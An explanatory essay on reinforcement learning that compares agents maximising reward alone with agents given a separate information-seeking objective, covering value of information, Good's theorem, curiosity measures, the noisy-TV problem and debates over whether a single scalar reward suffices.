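# Information-seeking as a separate objective alongside reward in learning agents

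## Reward, exploration and the value of information

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a learning agent acts, observes what follows and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. To do this well, it has to gather information. A designer can give the agent only a reward objective, so that it seeks information only where it expects this to increase later reward. Or the designer can add a separate information objective, under which learning something counts even if it never leads to more reward. Some researchers have proposed that animal curiosity works this way. Theorists have also studied idealised agents that pursue only knowledge, and people publicly disagree about whether companies should build AI systems to be curious above all else.

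An agent that pursues only reward already seeks information, and it is easy to underestimate how much. Any case for a separate information-seeking objective has to start from that fact.

### The agent and its beliefs

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis on software versions of idealised learning agents, describes learning as a game played in turns. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$. The environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the history. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value, meaning the highest expected sum of future rewards:

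$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \beta^k\, r_{t+k}\right]$$

The discount factor $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. Without it the sum could grow forever in an endless task. (In a task with a fixed number of steps, $\beta$ can simply be 1.)

A machine with three levers is enough to show how information enters into this.

- Lever A pays 0.6 on every pull.
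- Lever B pays 0.9 on every pull or 0.1 on every pull. The odds are even, and the agent does not know which kind of B it has.
- Lever C pays nothing. Pulling it reveals whether a coin glued inside the casing shows heads or tails, again at even odds. The coin has no bearing on what any lever pays.

Levers A and B alone would form a bandit, an environment with a single state in which the agent's only feedback is the reward. Lever C adds an observation unrelated to reward.

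The agent holds its uncertainty as probabilities over hypotheses. When it sees evidence $e$, it revises the probability of each hypothesis $h$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(e \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Before the first pull of B, the hypotheses "B pays 0.9" and "B pays 0.1" each have probability one half. A payment of 0.9 is certain under the first and impossible under the second, so a single pull shows which hypothesis is true. Aslanides points out that a hypothesis that starts at probability zero stays there whatever the agent sees, so theorists in this area give every hypothesis under consideration a nonzero starting probability.

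Two formulas from information theory turn "uncertainty" and "learning" into numbers. The entropy of a set of beliefs measures how uncertain they are:

$$H(P) = -\sum_h P(h)\log_2 P(h)$$

An even split between two hypotheses has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. Information gain measures how far an observation moves the beliefs. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

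$$IG(e) = \sum_h P(h\mid e)\,\log_2\frac{P(h\mid e)}{P(h)}$$

For the first pull of lever B, this comes to $1 \times \log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit, and the first pull of lever C also yields 1 bit. A noisier lever would yield less. Suppose B gave a reward of either 1 or 0, with a 90 per cent chance of 1 if it were the good kind and a 10 per cent chance if it were the bad kind. One pull would then move the agent from 50 per cent to 90 per cent confidence about which kind B is, a gain of about 0.53 bits.

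Information gain, averaged over everything the agent might observe, equals the expected fall in entropy. For a single observation, the two can differ. Evidence that lowers an agent's confidence from 90 to 50 per cent makes it less certain, yet the information gain is about 0.74 bits because the agent's beliefs have changed considerably.

### How much exploring reward alone will buy

Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, define exploitation as choosing the action with the highest learned value and exploration as making any other choice. They add that a trade-off between the two is not yet a dilemma. For that, exploration and exploitation must share one objective, namely reward, and the outcome must be uncertain before the agent acts. The agent then has to give up reward that it could have had, and only the prospect of more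 reward can justify the sacrifice. (Their own proposal, an agent in which information has a value of its own, drops the shared objective.)

Suppose the agent has two pulls of the three-lever machine and no discounting. Pulling A twice yields 1.2. Lever B pays only 0.5 on average, but if it pays 0.9 the agent can pull it again, for a total of 1.8, and if it pays 0.1 the agent can switch to A, for a total of 0.7. These totals average 1.25, so an agent that cares only about reward pulls B first, although it expects that pull to pay less than A would.

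Whether trying B is worthwhile depends on how many pulls the agent has left. With one pull left, it takes A. With a hundred, trying B first yields 74.75 on average, against 60 for staying with A. Discounting has a similar effect. In the two-pull game, the agent tries B only if $\beta$ is above two thirds. An agent that ignores B may therefore still be interested in information but have too few pulls left to use it.

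Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, gave the general calculation in *Information value theory* (1966). His example was a company that is bidding for a construction contract and wonders what it should pay to learn the lowest rival bid. The answer is the difference between what the company can expect if it chooses after learning and what it can expect if it chooses now:

$$VOI = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, e]\;-\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

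Here $a$ ranges over the available acts and $U$ is the resulting utility. Suppose the agent has one pull left. If it knows B's reward, it gets 0.9 half the time and 0.6 the other half, an average of 0.75. If it does not know, it pulls A and gets 0.6. The information is therefore worth 0.15. In the two-pull game, the agent gets this information by pulling B instead of A on the first turn, which lowers its expected reward on that turn by 0.1. The net gain is 0.05, the difference between the expected totals of 1.25 and 1.2.

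The instrumental value of information does not need a separate term in the agent's objective, because the value of the best policy already includes it. Calculating that value means alternating, at each step, between maximising over actions and averaging over percepts. The agent chooses each later action after seeing the earlier percepts, so the calculation already accounts for its ability to use what it will have learned.

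Even with three actions and only two possible percepts after each, looking ten steps ahead in this calculation means considering about sixty million branches, so practical systems approximate it. Peterson and Verstynen describe the usual approach as exploration for the sake of external reward, with small internal rewards as "breadcrumbs" along the way. Because these internal rewards are a means of finding external reward, the designer can shrink or drop them when they stop helping.

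### When free information cannot hurt

Pulling B means giving up some reward. If an agent can get information without giving up reward, a reward maximiser should never turn it down, with some provisos. This result is named after the British statistician I. J. Good, who proved it in a short note in 1967, but others had reached it, or come close, earlier. Frank Ramsey sketched a proof in the 1920s in a manuscript later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds another early version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) credits L. J. Savage's 1954 work as well as Good's, and extends the result to evidence that makes a proposition more probable without making it certain.

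The proof takes two lines. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all the observations it might have made:

$$\max_a \sum_e \sum_h P(h,e)\,U(a,h)$$

An agent that looks before choosing can pick a different act after each observation:

$$\sum_e \max_a \sum_h P(h,e)\,U(a,h)$$

The act that is best overall is still available after every observation, so the lower expression is always at least as large as the upper one. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this with tax policy. If each American state adopts the tax regime that maximizes its residents' total income, the national total is at least as high as it would be under the best uniform regime.

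Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that the gain is more than zero only if there is some chance that the observation will change the decision. If the agent would do the same thing whatever it saw, the gain is zero.

The provisos are stricter than the word "free" suggests. Ahmed and Salow take it to rule out every cost, including time and lost opportunities, and on that reading hardly any exploration by a working agent is free. Looking must also leave the payoffs unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with a film joke about a man who has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a subtler case, in which a reader who would enjoy a crime novel does better not to learn who the villain is before choosing a book. Knowing the villain leaves the novel itself unchanged but makes reading it less valuable.

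The agent must also be sure that it will revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to implant a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. An agent that expects someone to retrain it between the observation and the choice likewise has no guarantee that observing will help by its present standards.

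The proof also assumes that the possible observations do not overlap, so that exactly one of them is true. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with sixty possible hand positions, which an observer can read only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so "even" looks more likely although the truth is odd. Every other position also makes the wrong answer look more likely. If the observer is then offered a bet on odd and a bet on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins, an observer who has not looked buys neither, while one who has looked always buys the losing bet and could have known this beforehand. The example depends on a disputed view of perception, on which people can have evidence without knowing exactly what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow admit that this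 view is not obvious, but argue that a supposed platitude should not depend on whether it is correct.

The other exceptions depend on the theory of choice. Good worked within Savage's decision theory, which separates acts from the states of the world that determine their results. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails under evidential decision theory, where an agent rates an act by how good it would be to learn that it had performed that act. Schwarz argues that the theorem also fails under causal decision theory if someone has set the payoffs by predicting whether the agent would look. In one of his cases, looking out of a window cuts the expected payoff from a dollar to 50 cents. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem does not extend to agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to be represented by a single probability, at least under the plausible existing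 theories of how such agents should choose.

None of this applies to the lever machine, because pulling B reveals B's reward without changing it, nobody has predicted the agent's choices, and the possible results do not overlap. A reward maximiser would always accept a free report on B, and with a single pull left it would give up as much as 0.15 in reward for that report.

### A bit that never pays

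The same formula gives zero for lever C. The agent's best choice of lever is the same whether the coin shows heads or tails, so knowing the result cannot raise its reward. A pure reward maximiser would be indifferent to learning the result if doing so didn't use up a pull. But it does, and a pull is always worth at least 0.6, so the agent never pulls C, however many pulls it has. B and C each provide one bit of information, but only B's is worth a pull to an agent that maximises reward.

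An agent with a separate information objective might pull C. Suppose it adds up its reward and its information gain, and counts each bit as worth $\lambda$ units of reward. This number is its exchange rate. In the two-pull game its main options are these:

| Plan | Expected reward | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 1.20 | 0 bits |
| B, then the better of A and B | 1.25 | 1 bit |
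| B, then C only if B paid 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.5 bits |
| B, then C | 0.50 | 2 bits |

If $\lambda$ is below 0.6, this agent behaves exactly like the reward maximiser. Between 0.6 and 0.9, it pulls C only when B has turned out badly, because it then gives up a pull of A rather than a pull worth 0.9. Above 0.9, it pulls C even when B has turned out well, to find out about the coin.

To predict what a reward maximiser will do, an observer needs to know what it believes about reward and how far ahead it plans. Predicting an agent with a separate information objective seems harder, because the observer also needs to know how it trades reward against information and everything it has yet to learn, including things unrelated to reward. However, in any task much larger than the three-lever example, no one can compute the exact value of exploring for reward, so an agent that goes where there is most left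 to learn may be easier to predict. It is therefore an open question whether a separate information objective makes an agent easier or harder to predict and control.

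## What counts as information, and how each measure goes wrong

On the three-lever machine, the first pull of B or C brings one bit of information gain and one bit of surprise, and its outcome has one bit of entropy beforehand. The three measures agree because neither lever's outcome ever varies, so one pull tells the agent what every later pull of that lever will show. A designer could reward any of the three and get the same behaviour. In an environment with some randomness, the measures differ, and an agent rewarded for the wrong one may watch random static forever.

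### Five measures

The simplest measure is novelty, which depends only on how often the agent has been somewhere. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, a simulation study, compute the frequency of each state $s$ from the number of visits $C(s)$ and the total number of states $N$:

$$p(s) = \frac{C(s) + 1/N}{\sum_{s'} C(s') + 1}$$

The agent's reward for reaching $s$ is $-\log p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is how frequently it has visited $s$, so rarely visited states earn more reward. A $1/N$ term in $p(s)$ gives states the agent has never visited a small frequency instead of zero. This reward measures how novel a state is, which can differ from how much the agent has left to learn about it. An agent may be able to predict everything about a room it has never entered, and it may have passed a control panel a thousand times without learning what the buttons do.

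Prediction error, or surprise, depends on what the agent believes. If its model gave the outcome $o$ probability $\hat P(o)$, the reward is $-\log \hat P(o)$. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) uses the squared distance between the predicted and actual observations. This is equivalent, apart from constants, if the model's predictions are Gaussians with fixed variance. A large error shows that the model was wrong, but more experience won't necessarily improve its predictions.

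The entropy of an observation is the surprise that the agent expects before it looks. This is different from the entropy of its beliefs about which hypothesis is true. The two are easy to mix up, partly because information gain, the fall in the second, is one component of the first:

$$H(o) = \mathbb{E}[IG] + \sum_h P(h)\,H(o \mid h)$$

The last term is noise, the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. In the noisy version of lever B, the payment points to the right kind 90 per cent of the time. The first pull has one bit of entropy, of which 0.53 bits are expected information gain and 0.47 are noise. The second pull has 0.68 bits of entropy, of which only 0.21 are expected gain. After many pulls the agent is practically certain which kind of lever it has, but each further pull still has 0.47 bits of entropy, nearly all of it noise.

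Information gain therefore runs out. On average, an agent cannot learn more in total than the entropy of its initial beliefs, which is one bit for this lever. Entropy, however, can keep accumulating for as long as the agent pulls the lever.

Learning progress is the fall in prediction error that comes from updating the model. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, define it as

$$r = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_{\text{old}}] - \varepsilon_{\text{new}}$$

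where $\varepsilon$ is the logarithm of the mean squared prediction error. A second neural network supplies the first term by learning how wrong the previous version of the model tended to be in each situation. The thing to keep apart from learning progress is accuracy. A model that is already excellent makes no progress, and neither does a hopeless one that stays hopeless.

Learning progress is attractive as a practical stand-in for information gain. Calculating information gain directly requires keeping a probability for every possible model of the environment, which Hou and colleagues describe as computationally demanding and hard to scale to images. They prove, under simplifying assumptions that include independent observations with Gaussian noise, that their learning-progress reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero, and that the gain can never exceed a fixed multiple of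 the reward. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, meaning that more reward should indicate more gain. Their proof shows something weaker, because a large reward allows a large gain but doesn't guarantee one.

Other measures exist, including one that Peterson and Verstynen base on changes in the agent's memory, but these five show the main ways a measure can go wrong.

### A coin, a lever and a trap

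Suppose an agent can toss a coin it knows is fair, pull a lever, or step into a trap. The lever always pays the same amount, which is equally likely to be either of two values, but the agent doesn't know which. The agent can never leave the trap, and every observation there is the same whatever it does. The table shows what the agent gains from each option under each goal, with an extra row for an agent whose only goal is accurate prediction.

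| What the agent seeks | Tossing the fair coin | Pulling the lever | Sitting in the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | About 1 bit per toss, but ever more for unvisited places | Falls towards 0 | Falls towards 0 |
| Surprise | 1 bit per toss, forever | 1 bit, once | 0 |
| Entropy of observations | 1 bit per toss, forever | 1 bit, once | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 1 bit, once | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 on average | Positive until the model has learned the payment | 0 |
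| Accurate predictions | Never better than chance | Perfect after one pull | Perfect |

The measures differ most clearly in how they value tossing the coin. An agent that seeks surprise or entropy has no reason to stop once it has learned everything else, while one that seeks information gain gains nothing from tossing it at all. A novelty seeker eventually leaves. In a world of ten states, after a hundred tosses, it values another head at about one bit and a state it has never visited at about ten. But it leaves only because the coin has just two faces. If a screen shows a new random picture every second, and each picture counts as a new state, the novelty never wears off.

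The lever hardly separates them at all, which is why a designer who tests only in predictable environments could easily miss the difference.

The trap catches the agent in the last row. Laurent Orseau, the theorist who first proposed an agent with knowledge as its only goal, told Muehlhauser in the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* that if someone mistakes seeking knowledge for learning to predict all possible futures, the agent might just jump into a trap, because its predictions there would be as good as they could be. An agent that seeks any of the other five has a reason to stay out as long as it expects to find more of what it seeks elsewhere. An agent that seeks information gain loses that reason once it has nothing left to learn.

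### Noise in idealised agents

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) set out to improve on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that considers every computable environment and maximises expected reward. AIXI depends on a "teacher" to define its rewards, but Orseau's agent doesn't need one because its only goal is to explore its world completely.

The Shannon version of the knowledge-seeking agent gets a reward of $-\log \xi$, where $\xi$ is the probability that its weighted mixture of hypotheses gave to the history it has seen. The Square version gets $-\xi$. Both therefore favour histories they thought improbable. This works well in an environment with no randomness, because only the agent's ignorance can make an outcome look improbable there. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) lists both the entropy seeker and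 the information-gain seeker as strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, meaning that in the long run each does as well by its own measure as any agent could.

The 2011 design fails when the environment includes randomness. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the agent may take noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". Aslanides calls the Shannon version closely related to an older proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber to reward an agent for progress in compressing its observations. The two differ when the agent watches a fair coin. Schmidhuber's agent earns no reward for this, because it never finds a better way to compress a record of the tosses.

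Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed the design by making information gain the reward. They prove that the new agent, KL-KSA, does not treat noise as information and avoids inescapable traps. It also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, which is harder than predicting only the results of the actions it usually takes.

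Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested small working versions of all three agents in a ten-by-ten maze. One tile held a dispenser that gave out reward 75 per cent of the time. In the first set-up, the agents knew the maze's layout and the probability of reward, but not where the dispenser was. Once they had found it, its random rewards were the only remaining source of entropy, so the Square and Shannon agents stayed beside it, even though their goals did not include reward. KL-KSA had nothing more to learn and wandered at random.

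In the second set-up, the agents were also uncertain about the layout and how often each tile gave a reward. KL-KSA now found the dispenser early, ignored it and kept exploring. By step 440 it had discovered more than 90 per cent of the maze and was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited by refining its estimates of their reward rates.

KL-KSA used the same measure in both set-ups but behaved quite differently, because the designers had changed the list of things it could be unsure about. I think people can easily overlook this when they describe information gain as the fix for noise. It does fix the problem, but someone still has to decide what the information should be about.

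The planning software used in the experiments requires the smallest and largest rewards an agent could get. Information gain can't exceed the starting entropy, but the Shannon agent's reward has no upper limit in general, because it keeps growing as outcomes become less probable. The programmer therefore has to choose an arbitrary one.

### Noise in trained agents

Researchers who train neural networks mostly began with prediction error, which is far easier to compute than information gain. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari video games. The agents received no score and no signal that a game had ended. With the better of two screen encodings, they still collected more game reward than random play did in 75 per cent of the Atari games.

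In Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict as more bricks are hit. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so a curious agent tries to stay alive and scores points along the way. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next, so curiosity tends to raise the score. But in some games a curious agent scored worse than a random one.

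The same study includes a maze with a television that the agent can control. Burda and colleagues observe that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making any progress. This became known as the noisy-TV problem. Hou and colleagues distinguish two forms of it, one in which the screen is already on somewhere in the environment and one in which the agent turns it on.

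Researchers have tried several fixes. One, which Burda and colleagues used in that study, measures prediction error only in features of the observation that help identify the agent's last action. Leaves moving in the wind don't help identify that action, so this measure ignores them. A television with a remote control is harder to filter out this way, because the agent's actions change the picture.

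*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaces predicting the next observation with a different task. Each observation goes through a neural network with fixed random weights, and a second network is trained to reproduce the output. The second network's error is the bonus. Because the first network never changes, its output for a given observation is fixed, and the error shrinks as the observation becomes familiar, even if the agent cannot predict what it will see next. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first method to beat average human performance on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The method can still fail when a screen always shows new pictures, because each picture is unfamiliar and so produces a large error.

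Later methods try to separate noise from ignorance more directly. One trains several models and rewards disagreement between their predictions, since models with enough data should agree even about something random. Another estimates how noisy each transition is and subtracts that estimate from the prediction error.

Hou and colleagues compared seven methods on a version of MountainCar, a task in which a car has to climb out of a valley. They removed the usual rewards and added an action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited during training.

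| Source of the bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from states remembered in the episode | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Scaled distance between successive states | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
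| Prediction error in action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise hurt learning progress the least. Its lead over disagreement between models is weak evidence because there were only five runs, and its results varied by about 15 percentage points between them. Without noise, four of the other methods covered more ground. Adding noise moved the filter for action-related features from nearly the best to the worst, quite possibly because an action set off the noise and the filter keeps whatever is linked to actions.

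In a simpler test with images of handwritten digits, one image always led to itself and another led to a random digit. The learning-progress reward fell to zero for both after about 150 steps. The method that subtracts estimated noise took about 400 steps, and until then it gave a higher reward for the random transition. The method based on distance from remembered states never stopped giving that transition a higher reward. In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, the agent rewarded for learning progress reached the most places in both noisy versions (1,434 and 1,340), but another method was slightly ahead in the version without noise.

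The inventors of the new method ran these tests themselves, using artificial noise. Still, rewarding improvement seems to cope with noise much better than rewarding error. Hou and colleagues themselves describe robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

### Which measure is best depends on the test

A measure that handles noise well may still do badly in environments with other features. Gruaz and colleagues tested this with agents that kept an explicit estimate of every transition. They generated worlds of 100 states, with rooms joined by corridors. Some worlds had a "sink" room that was easy to enter, a "source" room with exits to everywhere, or a room in which actions had random results.

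Each agent pursued one of six rewards. The first three were novelty, surprise and information gain (measured by how much the agent's predictions changed). The fourth was an estimate of empowerment, which is roughly the agent's control over what happens next. The fifth combined surprise with variety in the agent's own actions, and the sixth favoured rare states and the bottlenecks that lead to isolated regions.

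Gruaz and colleagues then judged the agents by three standards: how quickly they discovered all the states, how accurate their model of the world became, and how evenly they spread their visits. Across 135 kinds of environment, information gain did best on average for discovery and accuracy, and novelty did best for even visits. The exceptions are informative:

- In worlds with a sink, novelty was the best reward for discovery, because agents that seek surprise or information gain try every action and keep falling into the sink.
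- In worlds with a source room, an accurate model requires many visits to the same room, which novelty discourages.
- When the states lay in a line with a sink attached, novelty was among the best rewards for discovery and accuracy. When they branched like a tree, it was among the worst, because the agent tended to miss parallel branches.

The measures suit different practical needs. Information gain did best when a reward was present from the start, or when it appeared late and the agent was told where. When a reward appeared late without any announcement, novelty did best because the agent was still revisiting places.

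On nearly every test, an equal mixture of novelty and information gain, or one weighted towards information gain, scored close to the best of the six rewards tested. But the agents had perfect memory, and the researchers had tuned how randomly the agents chose separately for each combination of reward, standard and environment. The designer would also still have to set the mixture's weight.

"Maximise information" can mean several different goals, and choosing one is part of specifying what the agent should do, just as writing a reward function is. The designer has to choose a measure and decide what the information should be about. The choice also determines how the agent behaves once it has learned everything. In the worlds with all four kinds of room, novelty seekers ended up visiting every state about equally often, and surprise seekers spent much of their time in the random room. Information-gain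 seekers drifted towards acting at random because no action would teach them anything.

A designer could pick the wrong measure and not notice for some time. Gruaz and colleagues had a randomly acting agent explore these worlds and recorded what each of the six rewards would have been at every step. While the agent was still learning, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87.

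## What makes two objectives separate

A designer who has chosen a measure of information still has to decide how to combine it with reward. There are at least five ways to do this:

- A weighted sum adds reward and information together, with each bit counting as $\lambda$ units of reward.
- A larger-of-two rule checks which quantity is bigger and follows that one. Peterson and Verstynen's switching rule, which hands control to an information-seeking or a reward-seeking policy, is of this kind.
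- A strict priority order ranks options by one quantity and uses the other only to break ties.
- A constraint sets a minimum for one quantity and maximises the other.
- Separate policies or phases keep the two apart. The agent might explore for a thousand steps, for instance, and then use what it has learned to pursue reward.

Suppose action X brings 0.5 units of reward and 0.5 bits of information, while action Y brings no reward and 0.6 bits.

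| Rule | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with $\lambda = 1$ | 1.0 | 0.6 | X |
| Larger of the two | 0.5 | 0.6 | Y |
| Reward first, information to break ties | 0.5 | 0 | X |
| Information first, reward to break ties | 0.5 | 0.6 | Y |
| Most information, with at least 0.3 reward | 0.5 | Ruled out | X |
| Most reward, with at least 0.55 bits | Ruled out | 0 | Y |

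An agent with separate phases would choose Y while exploring and X afterwards.

### Exchange rates, open and hidden

The weighted sum picks X at any exchange rate below 5 units of reward per bit, and Y at any rate above that. At least the designer can see the number that decides the matter. Nedergaard, in *An information-geometric approach to artificial curiosity*, writes the sum as

$$r(s) + \beta\,\bar r(s), \qquad \beta \ge 0$$

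where $r(s)$ is the ordinary reward for reaching state $s$, $\bar r(s)$ is the information reward, and $\beta$ plays the role of $\lambda$. His information reward has a second adjustable number, $\alpha$. One setting of $\alpha$ gives a bonus for states the agent has seldom visited, and another rewards it for spreading its visits as evenly as possible. The designer therefore has to choose both the kind of information reward and its price.

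The larger-of-two rule has an implicit exchange rate between information and reward, set by the choice of units. If the designer measures information with natural logarithms instead of logarithms to base 2, 0.6 bits becomes about 0.42 nats. The larger score for X is still its reward of 0.5, so the agent now picks X, even though neither action has changed.

A strict priority order avoids an exchange rate between reward and information because it never weighs one against the other. But an agent that puts reward first would give up any amount of information for a millionth of a unit of reward. Exact ties are rare when rewards can take any value, so information would hardly ever affect its choices. A constraint is less extreme, since the agent considers only the constrained quantity when it is below the minimum and only the other quantity when it is above.

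### Whether one reward is enough

An agent that pulls lever C just to see the coin may still be maximising a single number, the weighted sum of reward and information. So a sceptic could say that its designer has only added a term to the reward function.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes a different claim, that an agent maximising one reward in a rich environment would develop the abilities to perceive, remember, plan and learn because it needs them to get that reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, has to know which nuts are good and remember where it hid them. On this view, an agent doesn't need a separate goal of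 gaining knowledge. The paper adds that a single reward can also represent a weighted combination of several objectives.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted combinations leave out too much. Suppose an agent has three plans. One brings 1 unit of reward and no information, another brings 1 bit and no reward, and a compromise brings 0.4 of each. A designer who wants at least 0.3 units of reward, and then as much information as possible, would choose the compromise. Maximizing reward plus $\lambda$ times information never selects it, because the compromise beats the all-reward plan only if $\lambda$ is above 1.5 and the all-information plan only if $\lambda$ is below two thirds.

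An agent that can randomise could follow the all-reward plan 30 per cent of the time and the all-information plan otherwise, which meets the minimum on average and gains 0.7 bits. But with $\lambda = 1$, the weighted sum gives every mixture of the two plans the same score, so the agent has no reason to choose this one.

Vamplew and colleagues also point to the brain, where some regions may represent the value of different things in a common currency, but the value of food or water in that currency changes as an animal gets hungry or thirsty. This seems to me the weakest part of their case, because a single reward function can take hunger as an input. Their point about changing priorities is stronger. An agent that receives reward and information as two numbers can learn how each action affects both, and adjust quickly if someone changes their relative importance. An agent that has only received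 the total has no record of these separate effects, although the two agents could behave identically until the change.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward is enough for an agent to develop knowledge and learning, although they think several rewards might be more efficient. They also accept that an agent trained on a single reward might build its own internal rewards, including ones that drive exploration, but they think it is more practical for designers to provide them.

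### Which combinations fit into one reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, and of gambles over histories. A reward that depends only on the agent's latest observation and action, which they call a Markov reward, can express the goal if and only if the ranking meets five conditions:

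1. Completeness: for any two gambles, the ranking puts one above the other or counts them as equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change their order.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
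5. Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that experience.

A constraint can violate independence, the requirement that an agent's preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Bowling and colleagues show this with an environment that has four possible histories, but a simpler example with two actions, X and Y, is enough. Suppose the agent wants as much information as possible, provided that its expected reward is at least 0.5. X brings 0.5 reward and 0.5 bits of information, while Y brings no reward and 0.6 bits. The agent prefers X because Y falls below the minimum. If each action is replaced with a fair coin toss between that action and a third option worth 1 unit of reward and no information,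 the gamble with X brings 0.75 reward and 0.25 bits on average, and the gamble with Y brings 0.5 reward and 0.3 bits. Both gambles meet the minimum, so the agent now prefers the one with Y because it brings more information.

The larger-of-two rule reverses its ranking in the other direction. It ranks Y above X, but scores the gamble with X higher, at 0.75, than the gamble with Y, at 0.5.

A strict priority order passes this test but violates continuity. A reward-first agent prefers 1 unit of reward to 1 bit of information, and prefers the bit to nothing. Continuity then requires some gamble between the unit of reward and nothing to be exactly as good as the bit. But the agent prefers any nonzero chance of the reward to the bit, and it prefers the bit to a zero chance, so no such gamble exists.

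The weighted sum meets the first four conditions, but it breaks the fifth when the information term is information gain. Suppose the agent has pulled lever C and seen the coin. Pulling C again would bring it nothing, but pulling lever A would still bring 0.6. The first pull of C removed the value of one possible future without changing the value of the other, so no single factor can describe its effect on both. A reward that depends only on the latest observation therefore cannot express even this simple combination.

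This is easy to fix by letting the reward also depend on the agent's current beliefs, so that the agent is rewarded for the first look at the coin and not for the second. Bowling and colleagues note that any ranking that meets the first four conditions has a reward of this broader kind, which may depend on the whole history. Calculating it could therefore require a complete memory.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a similar result by another route. They ask when a single reward can rank every possible policy in the same order as a rule that combines several rewards. Their answer is that it can do so only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Strict priority orders and constraints fail, apart from degenerate cases such as a minimum that every policy meets. They do not discuss the larger-of-two rule, but used as a way of ranking whole policies,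 it generally fails for the same reason. (Their proof assumes that each separate reward depends only on the state and action, so to apply it to information gain, the state has to include the agent's beliefs.)

The result depends on what it means to express a goal. If it only means making the right policy come out best, a reward can do this for any fixed policy that always takes the same action in the same state, as Skalse and Abate show. In a finite task, a weighted sum with a large enough $\lambda$ will also select a policy that an information-first rule counts as best. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because training rarely finds the best policy. The designer will usually end up with a flawed policy, so the reward has to rank the flawed ones correctly too.

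A preference for variety can make even a single goal impossible to express as a reward for single steps. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no Markov reward that captures them. In an example that Bowling and colleagues take from it, the designer wants an agent to take different actions in two states but does not mind which action goes with which state. No Markov reward can capture this preference, because whether an action is good in one state depends on what the agent does in the other. Exploration often involves a similar preference, as when a designer wants an agent to try two doors but does not care which it tries first.

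Each phase can have its own reward, provided that the agent knows which phase it is in. But learning a separate policy for each phase is different from maximising the total reward over both, because an exploration policy that ignores the later phase might drain a battery that the reward-seeking policy will need.

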